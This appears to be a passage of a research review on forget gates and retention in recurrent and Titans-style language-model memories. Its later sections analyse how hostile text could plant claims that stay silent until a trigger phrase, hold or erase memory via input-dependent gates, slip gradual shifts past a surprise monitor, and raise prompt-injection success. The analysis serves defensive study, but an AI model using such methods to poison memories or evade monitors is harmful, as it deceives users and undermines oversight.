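The 370-million-parameter model has a memory of 12.9 million numbers, so it needs training sequences of about 62,000 tokens. The fit is very close (R² above 0.999), but it covers only a few model sizes and gives a negative length for the smallest memory, which holds 0.8 million numbers.

Chen and colleagues left Gated DeltaNet and Titans out of their study because those designs do more than decay their contents, so applying the line to them is a guess. If the line does hold for them, Kimi K3's memory of 109 million numbers would need training sequences of about 560,000 tokens. The 4,000-token sequences in the Titans experiments would be long enough only for a memory of up to about 1.6 million numbers (both figures derived here).

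Passing the million-token test also means less than the phrase "learned to forget" suggests, because the test detects whether predictions collapse and doesn't measure how long any one item lasts. After further training on longer sequences, the 370-million-parameter model retrieved the passkey almost perfectly from texts of 256,000 tokens, about four times the length at which forgetting begins according to the fitted line. The maximum text length for accurate retrieval grew exponentially with the size of the memory, by a factor of about 1.37 for each additional million numbers it stores. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the filler, which repeats the same few sentences and so adds little new information. A model that handles long text well can therefore still retain an unusual item from repetitive text for a very long time.

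### Length generalisation since 2024

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) later confirmed part of the pattern but questioned the explanation in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*. They propose that these models fail on long text because it puts the memory into states that never occurred in training. If so, a very full memory is harmless as long as the model was trained with full memories.

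They too found that more training made things worse. An 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens failed beyond that length only after training on more than 7.5 times as much data as recommended by the Chinchilla scaling laws, a standard rule for matching data to model size.

Their most useful measurement for judging drift, Effective Remembrance, compares the model's next-token probabilities after the full text with those after the same text with its beginning cut off. The distance between the two sets of probabilities runs from 0, when the beginning makes no difference, to 1. In a Mamba-2 with 1.3 billion parameters, cutting the first tokens of an 8,192-token text changed the predictions substantially. The earliest text had more influence in that model than is justified for ordinary language, whereas a forget gate should reduce the influence of early text.

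Buitrago Ruiz and Gu give 2,048 tokens as the training length of the released Mamba-2 models, while Chen and colleagues give 8,000. If 2,048 is correct, the three heads in layer 38 retained the first token through a text four times as long as any they had trained on.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu repaired the models by training them for a few hundred more steps, starting most sequences with the memory left over from an unrelated text. With 500 steps, about 0.1 per cent of the original training, models trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens kept working on sequences of up to 128,000, and very early tokens had less influence on the output. One reason may be that memory from an unrelated text doesn't help to predict the new one, so the training rewards the model for discounting it. After the extra training, however, the memory's norm was larger at almost every position. The model may have learned to read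 less from old content without removing it, and Buitrago Ruiz and Gu report no gate values that would show whether it did.

Newer work has not settled the question either. *Mamba Modulation* (2025) still describes length generalisation in such models as an open problem. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) compares models with different backbones, all trained on 1,024 tokens. The Mamba version retrieved 76 per cent of hidden items in texts of 2,000 tokens and 22 per cent at 16,000, while its score on more realistic long-text tasks barely changed over that range. An attention version retrieved 12 per cent at 2,000 tokens and none at 16,000. The newer memory therefore degrades more gradually than the Mamba-2 models did, but a falling retrieval rate can come from forgetting or from interference. Only retention curves for current designs, such as Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, would show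 whether they still keep too much.

### Units that learned to forget within two tokens

Training can also push strongly towards forgetting. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, added small memory units to a transformer with 125 million parameters and trained it on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Each unit computes a number M between 0 and 1 from the current token, and one type of unit keeps a fading maximum of it:

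Eₜ = max(Mₜ, γEₜ₋₁)

A second type keeps a running average. Training sets one constant per unit, γ, the fraction kept at each token. Oskin started γ at about 0.99, a half-life of 69 tokens, so that the units would have to learn any faster forgetting.

All of the trained gates forgot. The median half-life fell to 1.52 tokens for the fading maximum and 1.32 for the running average. None of the 1,536 fading-maximum units ended with γ above 0.963, a half-life of about 18 tokens. The units that Oskin could interpret fire on words that signal another word will soon follow, as "neither" does for "nor". A memory of one or two tokens is long enough for that, and a longer one would keep predicting "nor" after it was no longer likely. The model could also use ordinary attention for anything further back, so a longer memory in these units would have added little.

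The result holds in two models, each trained from a single random seed. Their units are far simpler than a Titans memory, since each unit stores one number and uses no keys or surprise signal. Unlike the gates in Titans, γ stays constant after training, so no input can make a trace in these units last longer than the largest γ allows. The 18-token half-life is therefore the worst case for this part of the model.

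### Decay and recovery in looped models

In *LSTM-UT*, Kavuncu and Hafez (2026) directly tested whether decay helps a model recover from damage. They used looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly to an internal state. The task was Rule 30, in which a row of 64 binary cells updates in steps, and each cell's next value depends on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. Each pass through the block had to advance the row by one step. The models had between 49,000 and 82,000 parameters, and the researchers trained each type with five random seeds, on up to 12 steps.

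The plain model adds the block's output to its state and carries everything forward. A second version is identical except that it first multiplies the old state by 0.9 (α = 0.1). The plain model lost the computation after 18 to 31 steps, while the version with decay was almost always exactly right at step 60.

To test recovery, Kavuncu and Hafez rotated the internal state by 0.6 radians at the sixth pass and examined the runs that eventually produced wrong cells. Between 52 and 94 per cent of these runs went back to applying Rule 30 correctly in six types of model with decay, compared with at most 10 per cent in three types without it. Small errors halved within 6 passes in the models with decay but took at least 32 passes to halve in those without. With a decay factor of 0.9, small errors shrank at a measured rate of 0.098 per pass, against the 0.105 that the factor would produce by itself,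 so nearly all of the recovery from them came from the decay. With a factor of 0.5, the learned block offset about a third of the decay's effect.

Here, "recovery" means that the model applies the correct rule again, even though the row is still wrong. Rule 30 is chaotic, and a wrong row never turns back into the right one. Similarly, a recovered language model would reason normally again while still believing a planted claim.

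Other results in the same study limit how far decay can be trusted:

- After a rotation of 1.0 radian, fewer than 1 per cent of runs recovered with the factor of 0.9. Two types with much stronger decay still recovered in 55 to 58 per cent.
- A model with an extra memory that never decayed recovered in 80 per cent of runs, but often not for long. In one of its failed seeds, 92 per cent of damaged runs returned to the rule and only 5 per cent were still following it at step 60.
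- Adding the factor of 0.9 to a model that already had an input-dependent gate was much less reliable. Only two of five seeds reached step 60, and 39 per cent of damaged runs recovered.

These models also differ greatly from a neural long-term memory. Their decay acts between passes over one input, whereas a forget gate in Titans acts between tokens of a text. The researchers set the value of 0.9 themselves, so the experiment shows the effect of decay but not whether training would produce it. The damage was a rotation of the state that no attacker had optimised. A second task, recalling earlier rows, rewarded the opposite behaviour. After 20 steps, the two types with input-dependent gates and no fixed decay recalled about 70 per cent of rows exactly, compared with 54 per cent for the plain model. No fixed decay improved on the plain model.

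### Gate values from a Titans-type memory

Behrouz and colleagues published no gate values for Titans. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri rebuilt the model in *Titans Revisited* (2025) because no official code was available, but they too reported only task scores. When they froze the rest of the model and updated only the memory, performance barely changed over 50 passes through the data. They list the gates' behaviour as one of several possible causes.

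*Decision Titan* (Waide and Lieck, 2026) appears to report the only published values. It puts a Titans memory into a small model that chooses actions. In the test, an agent receives a list of instructions, waits, and then has to repeat the list. The model has three layers, attends to five timesteps at a time, and updates its memory once per block of five. With a wait of 100 timesteps, an instruction has to survive about 21 updates.

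In a successful run, the forget gate stayed at about 0.3. Waide and Lieck point out that this would leave only 0.056 per cent of the original write after 21 updates, too little to use. The model succeeded because of momentum. In every successful run that used momentum, exactly one of the memory's four heads kept η at about 0.95, and none did in failed runs.

Under the formula for a write with momentum, the write grows to about 2.5 times its initial size within six updates if both values belong to the same head and stay constant. After 21 updates it is still about 1.3 times its initial size, more than 2,000 times what the gate alone would leave (derived here). The early growth is consistent with Waide and Lieck's observation that models that could recall instructions after a long wait sometimes failed after a shorter one. They attributed this to the stored signal needing time to build up.

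Training settled on a lower gate when momentum was removed. No run without momentum learned the task in the normal training time. After longer training with a wait of 50 timesteps, two runs succeeded, both with a gate of about 0.05. That gate keeps 0.95 of the memory at each update, the same fraction that η carried forward in the runs with momentum. The long-run half-life was therefore the same with and without momentum, about 13.5 updates or 68 timesteps (derived here). Someone who looked only at the gate would wrongly conclude that the runs with momentum forgot about seven times faster.

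Recall still failed when the wait grew beyond about 1.7 times the training length. Recall declined in the same way with and without momentum, so Waide and Lieck think the gate is not the main cause. They blame later updates, which keep changing the memory's weights even when there is nothing relevant to store.

This experiment uses the same update rule as Titans, but in a tiny model on an artificial task, and the gate values come from a handful of runs. The task rewards remembering and never penalises it. A language model reads text in which old content is sometimes useful and sometimes misleading, and its gates could settle at almost any value.

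### Typical text and worst-case text

The measurements are consistent with training setting whatever rate of forgetting works best on the training data. Mamba-2 had room to keep everything and benefited from doing so. Oskin's units benefited from forgetting almost at once, and the agent in the waiting task had to hold an instruction until the signal came. None of these tasks included hostile text that the model should have dropped, so none trained the gate to drop it.

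Where a gate depends on the input, its average on ordinary text therefore does not limit how much of a write it could keep on other text. Suppose that a head's gate averages 0.001 on ordinary text. After 8,000 tokens, less than 0.04 per cent of a write remains. If some other text lowers the same gate to 3.7 × 10⁻⁷, the level that some Mamba-2 heads reach, 99.7 per cent remains after the same number of tokens (derived here, with an illustrative starting value).

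Training may not prepare a model even for harmless text. Chen and colleagues gave RWKV-6 and another gated model, HGRN-2, prompts made up only of line breaks. Both models' predictions became much worse well before the prompts reached the training length. Researchers checking a trained gate should therefore test strange and monotonous text as well as typical documents, and run past the training length. They should report the heads that forget most slowly instead of the mean, and record momentum alongside the gate.

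Measured forgetting also depends on numerical precision. Chen and colleagues ran their models in 32-bit arithmetic and noted that BF16, a common 16-bit format, introduces errors of around 0.001 in the fraction kept. That is about 2,700 times the average gate in the heads that kept the first token (derived here), so a head with a true half-life in the millions of tokens could appear in a 16-bit log to have a half-life of a few hundred tokens, or not to forget at all.

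## Checking whether surprise keeps unusual content longer

The forget gate multiplies the whole memory by the same factor, so adjacent writes fade at the same rate whether their content is unusual or ordinary. Unusual content can still outlast ordinary content if the memory writes it more strongly, if later text overwrites less of it, or if training and testing favour models that keep it.

*On Memory* (2025), which compares memory mechanisms for world models (models that predict how a scene will develop), describes Titans as preserving memories based on surprise or novelty rather than recency. The equations support this less clearly, because surprise sets the size of a write and the gate then shrinks all writes alike. In the comparison, Titans did worse than the baseline on most measures of image reconstruction. *On Memory* attributes this partly to the use of surprise, since recent frames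 matter most for predicting the next one, and partly to a common training shortcut that biases the gradients. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of surprise.

### How much extra time a larger write buys

In a matrix memory with keys of length 1, the size of a write is proportional to the error. Suppose all values have length 1 and the memory returns ordinary values with an error of 0.05. For an unfamiliar key it returns almost nothing, so the error is about 1 and the write is 20 times as large. The error would reach 2 only if the new value were the exact opposite of the stored one, so the ratio depends mainly on how accurate the memory already is on ordinary text (derived here, with illustrative numbers).

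A write that starts 20 times as large needs ln 20 / −ln(1 − α) tokens to shrink to the size of a fresh ordinary write. At α = 0.001, that is about 3,000 tokens. Each doubling of the write's initial size adds only one half-life to this time, as the table shows (derived here).

| α | Extra tokens from a write 2 times as large | 20 times as large | 400 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 298 | 596 |
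| 0.001 | 693 | 2,990 | 5,990 |
| 0.0001 | 6,930 | 30,000 | 59,900 |
| 0.00001 | 69,300 | 300,000 | 599,000 |

At α = 0.001, a write would have to be about 3 × 10⁴³ times as large as an ordinary one to last 100,000 tokens longer. Lowering the forgetting gate to α = 0.0001 makes every write last ten times as long. Weakening the gate is therefore a far more effective way to make an input persist than increasing its surprise.

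The comparison with fresh writes matters because a query reads the whole memory at once. If ordinary writes have size 1 and point in unrelated directions, they add up to a memory of size about 22 at α = 0.001. A write of size 20 makes up 44 per cent of the memory's squared size when it arrives, but only 0.2 per cent after 3,000 tokens. However, the unusual token always remains 20 times as strong as ordinary text of the same age, so it may dominate whatever the model still has from that part of the document (derived here).

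### What momentum adds after a surprise

Behrouz and colleagues describe their memory as storing tokens that are surprising or near surprising ones. Momentum enlarges the updates that follow a surprise. At η = 0.9, the momentum left from a write 20 times the ordinary size adds more to the memory at each of the next 28 tokens than a new ordinary token does (derived here).

In a matrix memory, though, this leftover momentum consists of the surprising token's own key and value. It strengthens the memory of that token but adds nothing about its neighbours unless their keys are similar, which they often will be because Titans passes keys and values through a short convolution that mixes each token with a few earlier ones. In the group's later models the convolution spans four tokens, so the keys and values of the three tokens after an unusual one include part of it, and those tokens may cause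 large errors themselves. In a deep memory all keys share the same weights, so the leftover momentum also changes what the memory returns for unrelated keys.

Momentum makes unusual content last longer than ordinary content only if η is higher after it. With a constant η, momentum enlarges all writes by the same factor, so the unusual write is still 20 times the size of an ordinary one. If η were 0.9 after the unusual token and 0 after an ordinary one, the unusual write would take about 5,300 tokens to shrink to the ordinary size, up from 3,000 (derived here).

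### Why unusual keys escape overwriting

Overwriting affects retention more than write size does. In the earlier difference equation, each new token in a matrix memory multiplies old content by 1 − α − 2θ along the token's key and by 1 − α at right angles to it.

If α = 0.001, 2θ = 0.1 and 100 ordinary tokens all use one key, about 0.002 per cent of the older content under that key remains (0.899¹⁰⁰), compared with about 90 per cent of the content under an unrelated key (0.999¹⁰⁰). The gate shrinks both by the same factor, so the whole difference comes from overwriting (derived here, with illustrative settings).

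Real keys are seldom exactly at right angles. If the unusual key overlaps with the ordinary one, the 100 tokens erase the overlapping part and leave the rest. The table shows how strong the unusual content is afterwards when the model queries it with the unusual key. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two keys, 0 for unrelated keys and 1 for identical ones (derived here).

| Similarity to the ordinary key | Share left after 100 tokens |
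|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 68% |
| 0.9 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.002% |

One ordinary key thus does little damage to anything that isn't very similar to it. But ordinary text uses many keys, and together they may cover every direction. If keys were spread evenly over 128 dimensions, each token would remove on average a further 0.1/128, or 0.08 per cent, of any old content. That would shorten the half-life at α = 0.001 from 693 tokens to 389. At α = 0.00001, the half-life would fall from 69,300 tokens to about 880, and overwriting would cause nearly all of the forgetting (derived here).

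An unusual write therefore survives for long only if ordinary keys leave some directions almost untouched. Behrouz and colleagues don't report how their keys are spread. The design suggests that all keys overlap somewhat, because Titans computes them with an activation function called SiLU, which pushes large negative numbers to almost zero and leaves large positive ones nearly unchanged. For random inputs, two such keys have an average similarity of about 0.12 instead of 0 (derived here). That still leaves plenty of room for directions that ordinary keys barely touch. Measuring the spread in a trained model would require little more than recording its keys on a sample of ordinary documents.

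The argument applies only to memories that overwrite by key. Mamba-2 only adds to its memory, so both kinds of content in the example would keep 90 per cent.

### Durable content is mostly silent

Content stored under an unrelated key has no effect until a similar query arrives. A query with similarity 0.1 to the unusual key returns a tenth as much of the content as the key itself would. A model could read a planted claim about an obscure product, behave normally for 5,000 tokens, and repeat the claim when someone names the product. At α = 0.0001, about 61 per cent of the claim would remain in memory by then if no other token had used a similar key (derived here).

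By contrast, many later queries return content stored under common keys, but many later tokens also overwrite it. An attacker who wants a lasting change in the model's general behaviour needs a key that later queries use often but later writes rarely use. Such keys can exist because Titans computes queries and keys with different trained matrices. This division between common and rare keys does not hold in a deep memory, where a write under one key can change what the memory returns for all the others.

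### Needles as harmless unusual content

A needle-in-a-haystack test hides a short statement, the needle, in long unrelated text and asks the model to recall it at the end. The needle is harmless but out of place, so needle recall is the best-documented stand-in for recall of planted text. Behrouz and colleagues used three versions of the test from RULER, a benchmark for long texts, and labeled them PK, N and W. PK hides the needle in synthetic noise. The table shows the percentage of needles that each model found in texts of 16,000 tokens.

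| Model | PK | N | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 88.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Mamba-2 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeltaNet | 71.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| Titans, memory alone | 96.2 | 80.2 | 80.6 |
| Titans, memory as a context | 98.4 | 97.4 | 95.2 |

The older designs lost the most accuracy as inputs grew longer. On version N, Mamba-2 found 98.4 per cent of needles at 2,000 tokens and none at 16,000, while the Titans memory used on its own fell from 100 per cent to 80.2. Behrouz and colleagues attribute its advantage over TTT to momentum and the forget gate. They attribute its advantage over Mamba-2 to its deep memory and to its ability to remove a single stored item, which Mamba-2 cannot do.

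Forgetting improved recall in the ablation too. Removing weight decay from the complete memory lowered its long-context recall score from 92.68 to 85.60 per cent, nearly doubling the share of wrong answers. Other parts mattered about as much. Removing momentum instead lowered the score to 87.12, and replacing the deep memory with a linear one lowered it to 85.34.

All these figures come from the group that designed Titans. Di Nepi and colleagues reimplemented it and confirmed that the memory helps. It raised one ranking score for film recommendations from 0.34 to 0.43. But their sequences were at most 512 tokens long, so they didn't test recall at lengths near 16,000 tokens. They also could not match the published results on time series.

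The outer loop trained the gates in these models on 4,000-token stretches of web text, not on needle tests, which came afterwards. The one exception is BABILong, a benchmark in which a model has to combine facts scattered through a very long document. For part of that comparison, Behrouz and colleagues fine-tuned Titans on the task itself, which trains the memory directly to keep isolated facts. Needle tests can also favour certain designs, since researchers tend to publish and build on the models that score well.

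Newer training methods may make such rewards routine. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) adds questions about earlier text during post-training, which follows the main training run. The gradients from these questions train the fixed parts of the model to control what the memory stores. If many of the questions ask about isolated details, the memory would presumably learn to keep unusual content. Questions best answered by ignoring a planted claim could have the opposite effect.

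### How forgetting can protect a needle

A gate can help retrieve a needle even though it shrinks the needle along with everything else. The filler also takes up room in the memory, and shrinking it reduces the interference that a query for the needle returns.

Suppose a text of 16,000 tokens has its needle exactly in the middle. The memory writes additively, with equal writes and random 128-dimensional keys. Three settings of the gate give different amounts of interference at the end of the text (derived here):

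- With no gate, the interference is typically 11.2 times as large as the needle.
- With a constant gate of 0.0001, it is 13.6 times as large, because the gate has been shrinking the needle while new filler arrived at full size.
- With a gate of 1 at the needle and 0 afterwards, it is 7.9 times as large. The gate has removed the filler before the needle without touching the needle's own write.

In this example a constant gate of any strength does harm, although a weak one would help if the needle were near the end of the text. A gate helps most if it clears the memory before the needle and then stays low. Some heads or channels can also forget filler while others keep the needle. Writing the needle 20 times as strongly helps even more than the best of the three gate settings, because it divides all three figures by 20 and makes the needle stand out above the interference.

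This account fits the results that Behrouz and colleagues give in *It's All Connected* for DeltaNet, which has no gate, and Gated DeltaNet, which differs mainly in having one. The gate raised recall from 15.4 to 91.8 per cent on version N at 4,000 tokens, but lowered it from 98.6 to 90.0 per cent on version PK at 8,000 tokens. Synthetic noise may add so little new content that there is hardly anything worth forgetting, so the gate only damages the needle.

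No gate values have been published for Titans, so whether its gate clears and then holds is unknown. The gate might instead help by keeping the memory at a size that the rest of the model can read. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu favour the explanation that models fail on long text when the memory is not kept to such a size. If the gate does clear and hold, it would also protect a planted instruction, unless it can distinguish the instruction from a useful fact.

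Strong writes don't seem essential for recall. Moneta, a model in *It's All Connected*, uses a loss based on the cube of the error, so an error 20 times as large produces a write 400 times as large. Moneta found 93.5 per cent of needles on average, and Yaad, which caps its writes, found 92.9 per cent. The models also use different forget gates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of write size. Still, the small gap is what one would expect if the time a write lasts grows only with the logarithm of its size.

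### Recall on request and unprompted influence

A model's success at finding a needle is fairly weak evidence of drift. The question at the end of the test closely resembles the needle, so it produces the kind of query that retrieves silent content. A model could pass every needle test without the needle ever affecting its answers about anything else.

The test also gives little information about how much of the needle survives. Recall succeeds if the needle stands out from the interference, whether 5 per cent of the original write remains or 95 per cent. A failed answer doesn't show that the needle has gone either, as the Mamba-2 results showed. Judging manipulation requires persistence tests that compare a model's behaviour on unrelated requests with and without the planted text.

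High recall does show that a memory with a trained forget gate can keep a single out-of-place sentence available for 16,000 tokens. This matters for safety because it may be long enough for an attack triggered later by a particular phrase.

### Repetition and noise

Repeating one sentence token by token can't make the writes grow indefinitely, because the error shrinks as the memory learns the claim. Paraphrases partly avoid this limit. If the memory has fully learned a claim under one key, a paraphrase whose key has a similarity of 0.5 to it still produces half the original error. The memory then also stores the claim under the new key, so a wider range of later queries will return it (derived here).

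Random input is a different problem because repetition never makes it predictable. Researchers encountered this in work on curiosity, where an agent that learns by trial and error receives a reward for exploring. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original 1991 formulation made the reward equal to the agent's prediction error. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that this soon caused problems in environments with any randomness. Static on a television is never predictable, so an agent can earn rewards indefinitely by watching it.

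*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) carried out this thought experiment by adding a noisy television to a virtual maze. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. Giving the agent a remote control for the television exposed a weakness in a method designed to ignore everything the agent could not influence.

The first remedy also dates from 1991 and rewards errors that fall over time, on the reasoning that noise never gets easier to predict. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) points out a weakness in this approach: a single update can greatly reduce error on random input too, so the measured progress is noisy. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) also proposes rewarding improvement in the model instead of error, but still describes robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

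The comparison with a neural memory holds only in part, because a memory doesn't choose what it reads and so can't get stuck in front of the television. It can still waste capacity on noise, and how long the noise lasts again depends on the keys. Suppose one key keeps arriving with a random value of 1 or −1. The best possible answer is 0, so the error stays at about 1 however long this continues, and every write is strong. But each write also weakens the earlier ones, and with α = 0.001 and 2θ = 0.1 a given random value loses half its strength in under seven tokens. Noise that arrives with a new key each time isn't overwritten this way, so it lasts as long as any other unusual content (derived here).

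### Learned discounts

The outer loop can offset the effect of surprise by learning a small step size θ for certain tokens. If a token causes 20 times the usual error but θ is a twentieth of its usual value, the write is the usual size. Web text contains many typing errors, tracking codes and garbled characters that don't help predict what follows, so lowering θ for them should reduce the training loss. The gate can also help by rising after a stretch of noise ends.

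In the variant that uses memory as a context, attention filters the text before the memory stores it. Behrouz and colleagues argue that this helps the memory keep only useful information from each segment. They do not test the claim on noise or hostile text.

These discounts are learned from ordinary documents, which limits their reliability. A model can learn that a broken web address is worthless because it has seen thousands. But unusual input is unlike the training data, so the trained functions could give it any values of θ and α. A text that gets a high θ and a low α will be written strongly and forgotten slowly.

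### Surprise measures error, not harm

The size of the gradient is only a loose guide to how much an input differs from past data, although Behrouz and colleagues introduce surprise by claiming that a larger gradient means a larger difference. The gradient measures how far the memory's output for one key is from one value. Noise with the same statistics as earlier noise produces a large gradient every time, and a new topic whose values happen to be short produces a small one.

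The strength of a write depends even less on whether the content is harmful. In their post for a general audience, Behrouz and colleagues give a single typo in a large document as an example of an outlier that a model can overreact to. That harmless typo may get a stronger write than a persuasive false argument in fluent prose, which may get a weak one because each sentence follows naturally from the one before.

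Small surprises can also add up to a large change. Suppose the memory returns 0 for some key, and an attacker wants it to return 1. With α = 0.001 and 2θ = 0.1, a single token with the value 1 causes an error of 1 and moves the answer only to 0.1. If the attacker instead raises the value by 0.01 at each of 100 tokens, the error never exceeds 0.11, but the memory ends up returning 0.90 (derived here). A monitor that flagged large surprises would catch the single token and miss the gradual shift, which moved the answer nine times as far.

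This slow approach writes under a key that the text keeps using, so what it stores should also fade quickly once other text uses that key for something else. If the conversation stays with the attacker's version of the topic, nothing overwrites it. If the topic doesn't come up again until someone asks about it, only the gate and chance overlaps with other keys weaken it. Whether the manipulation lasts then depends very little on how surprising it was.

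### Tests with hostile content

Searches of arXiv found no direct test of hostile or manipulative content in a surprise-gated memory. The calculations above are therefore based on the update rules and on experiments with harmless needles.

The closest experiments are on agents that store their memories as text. The benchmark *MemoryDojo* (2026) plants poisoned instructions in such a memory, with many other memories before and after them, and tracks them over many sessions. A single poisoned observation could influence behaviour in later sessions. The systems tested differed substantially in how often they retrieved the poison, how far it spread into other memories, and how much it changed the agent's behaviour.

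Those results don't apply directly to a neural memory, which has no separate entries to retrieve or delete. The benchmark's design would transfer better, because it measures retrieval and behaviour separately. A similar experiment on Titans could plant sentences that make the same claim but differ in surprise, and record the gates, the keys and the model's later answers for each. Comparing a surprising sentence under a common key with an unsurprising one under a rare key would show whether surprise or key rarity makes content last.

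## Checking whether the input can control the gate

Titans computes α, η and θ from the current token, so whoever supplies the text partly controls how the memory updates. Text from a web page, a user or the developer's system instruction can raise or lower forgetting.

Behrouz and colleagues also suggest computing one set of values for each chunk, which would speed up training. An unusual token could then change the gate for every other token in its chunk, including tokens written by someone else (derived here).

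### One word and ten gates

Input-dependent forgetting became common in large recurrent language models with *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023). In Mamba and Mamba-2, one gate controls both forgetting and writing. Titans controls them separately, with α for forgetting and θ for writing, so results from Mamba only partly apply to Titans.

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, show that very little text can move the gates. They gave two Mamba-2 models, with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters, a name to look for and then a phonebook of 150 or 400 entries. Adding the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the larger model's accuracy on long phonebooks.

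They then ran the model on the unmarked phonebook but replaced the gate values at the ten digits of the right number with those from the marked phonebook. Accuracy rose almost to the marked level, and the reverse swap lowered it to the unmarked level. The added word therefore worked mainly by changing the gates at these ten later tokens. Scaling those gates up or down by hand moved accuracy to nearly 100 per cent or nearly zero.

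A token can thus affect the gates of later tokens as well as its own. In the first layer, a gate depends on the current token and, through the short convolution, a few before it. Higher layers receive input that already contains information from earlier text, so their gates can depend on tokens much further back. In the unmarked phonebooks, the only clue to the right entry was a request that could be hundreds of tokens earlier. That information took nearly ten layers to become clear in the model's representation of the entry, and several more to affect the gates. Yarden and colleagues found that this was often too late in the network to help.

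### Holding the gate near 0 and driving it near 1

Someone could misuse an input-dependent gate by supplying text that holds it near 0, so that the memory keeps what it just stored, or pushes it near 1, so that the memory loses everything stored earlier.

Erasing memory takes much less text than preserving a planted claim. One token with α = 0.9 removes nine tenths of the memory, and six tokens with α = 0.5 leave 1.6 per cent of it. Preserving a claim requires a low gate at every later token, and the attacker may not supply most of those tokens. Suppose α is normally 0.001 and an attacker follows a planted claim with 500 tokens that hold α at 0. When ordinary text resumes, the claim is only 1.65 times as strong as it would have been if α had stayed at 0.001 (derived here).

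An attacker would gain more by lowering the forgetting gate while the model reads other people's text. If a hostile passage halved α from 0.001 to 0.0005 for the next 5,000 tokens, 8.2 per cent of what the passage wrote to memory would remain instead of 0.7 per cent (derived here). The phonebook experiment makes such influence plausible, but it used harmless text, and the useful effect was to write an entry more strongly rather than to protect an old one.

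Gates can stay very low. *Sessa* (2026) points out that Mamba keeps distant content only if its gate stays near zero through a long run of tokens. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba on an artificial recall task with sequences of 256 tokens, and it still answered perfectly on sequences of more than a million. If an item had to be kept over that whole length, an average gate above 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ would have removed over half of it (derived here). Chen and colleagues found that some Mamba-2 heads also keep almost everything on ordinary text.

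Preservation happens in trained models, but the idea that an attacker could deliberately cause it with hostile text is only inferred from the equations. There is experimental evidence of erasure in Mamba-based models. No published work appears to test either failure in a Titans memory.

Preservation is a greater concern in Titans because α is separate from θ. In Mamba, a gate near 0 also prevents the memory from storing new text, so a long stretch of such gates would probably noticeably harm the model's performance. A Titans memory can keep the old claim while learning from new text as usual (derived here).

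### The hidden-state poisoning study

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) tests whether short texts can make Mamba-based models lose information they have already read. Its benchmark, RoBench-25, uses 120 abstracts of research papers, each with two true-or-false questions. A model reads one abstract, then six unrelated ones, and answers questions about the first. In the attacked version, a short disruptive text follows the first abstract.

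The skill score is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. The table gives the clean score and the average, calculated for this report, over seven disruptive texts. The last two models also received a reminder, just before the questions, to focus on the first abstract.

| Model | Type | Clean score | Average when attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 2.8 billion parameters | recurrent | 0.242 | 0.091 |
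| Pythia, 2.8 billion | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.053 |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini, 52 billion | hybrid | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Mamba-2 | recurrent | 0.117 | 0.133 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | hybrid | 0.892 | 0.926 |

Mamba's score fell by 62 per cent on average, but its clean score was already low. The share of correct answers fell from about 62 per cent to about 55, where guessing gives 50 (derived here). The effect is still unlikely to be noise, because five of the seven texts lowered accuracy significantly over all versions of the prompt, by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points.

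The table makes the comparison with Transformers look cleaner than it is. Pythia has the same size and training data as Mamba, but its accuracy was close to chance before the attack and could hardly fall further. SmolLM3 answered nearly everything correctly with or without the attack, but unlike Mamba, it had been trained to follow instructions. Le Mercier and colleagues know of no comparable Mamba model with such training, and they base their claim that the weakness is architectural on the mechanism instead.

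The mechanism has some direct support. After one disruptive text, the memory in Mamba's first layer pointed in almost the same direction with and without a preceding abstract (cosine similarity 0.997). A strong new write could produce much of that similarity without erasing earlier content, but in Mamba the gate setting that strengthens a write also increases erasure.

Wiping the first layer does not fully explain the wrong answers. Most of the texts that the researchers optimised to wipe this layer did so more thoroughly than the simple texts but harmed the answers less. The harm correlated much more closely with the size of the outputs in a band of middle layers. The study therefore shows that text can overwrite a recurrent memory and can make Mamba lose information, but it only partly establishes the link between the two.

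Obeying hostile requests is unlikely to explain Mamba's loss of accuracy, because one disruptive text with harmless content still lowered it by 5.4 points.

Mamba-2 resisted the original seven texts better. They had mixed effects on its score, which was even lower than the earlier model's without them. A targeted search then found other texts that reduced Mamba-2 to guessing. This result matters for judging Titans, because both models apply a single fraction to a whole matrix. Passing a test on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a gate is robust, because other inputs may still push it towards 1.

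### Mixed results in hybrid models

The two hybrid models in the study, which combine recurrent memories with attention, mostly withstood the simple texts. Jamba barely changed, even though seven eighths of its blocks are Mamba blocks. Nemotron improved slightly with six of the texts and fell to 0.683 with the seventh.

One optimised input reduced Jamba's accuracy to chance. It had the same effect on Pythia, which has no recurrent memory, so Le Mercier and colleagues attribute the drop to a failure that is not specific to recurrent memory. Instruction-trained Transformers with 3 to 70 billion parameters resisted the input.

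Jamba did worse in tests of prompt injection, where text inside the input tries to make the model perform a different task. Adding disruptive text raised attack success from 0.490 to 0.743 in Jamba and from 0.403 to 0.510 in a Llama Transformer with 8 billion parameters, but lowered it from 0.272 to 0.165 in one with 70 billion. The larger rise in Jamba fits the idea that erasing the original task makes room for a new one. But the models also differ in training, and the smaller Transformer became more vulnerable too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the gate's effect.

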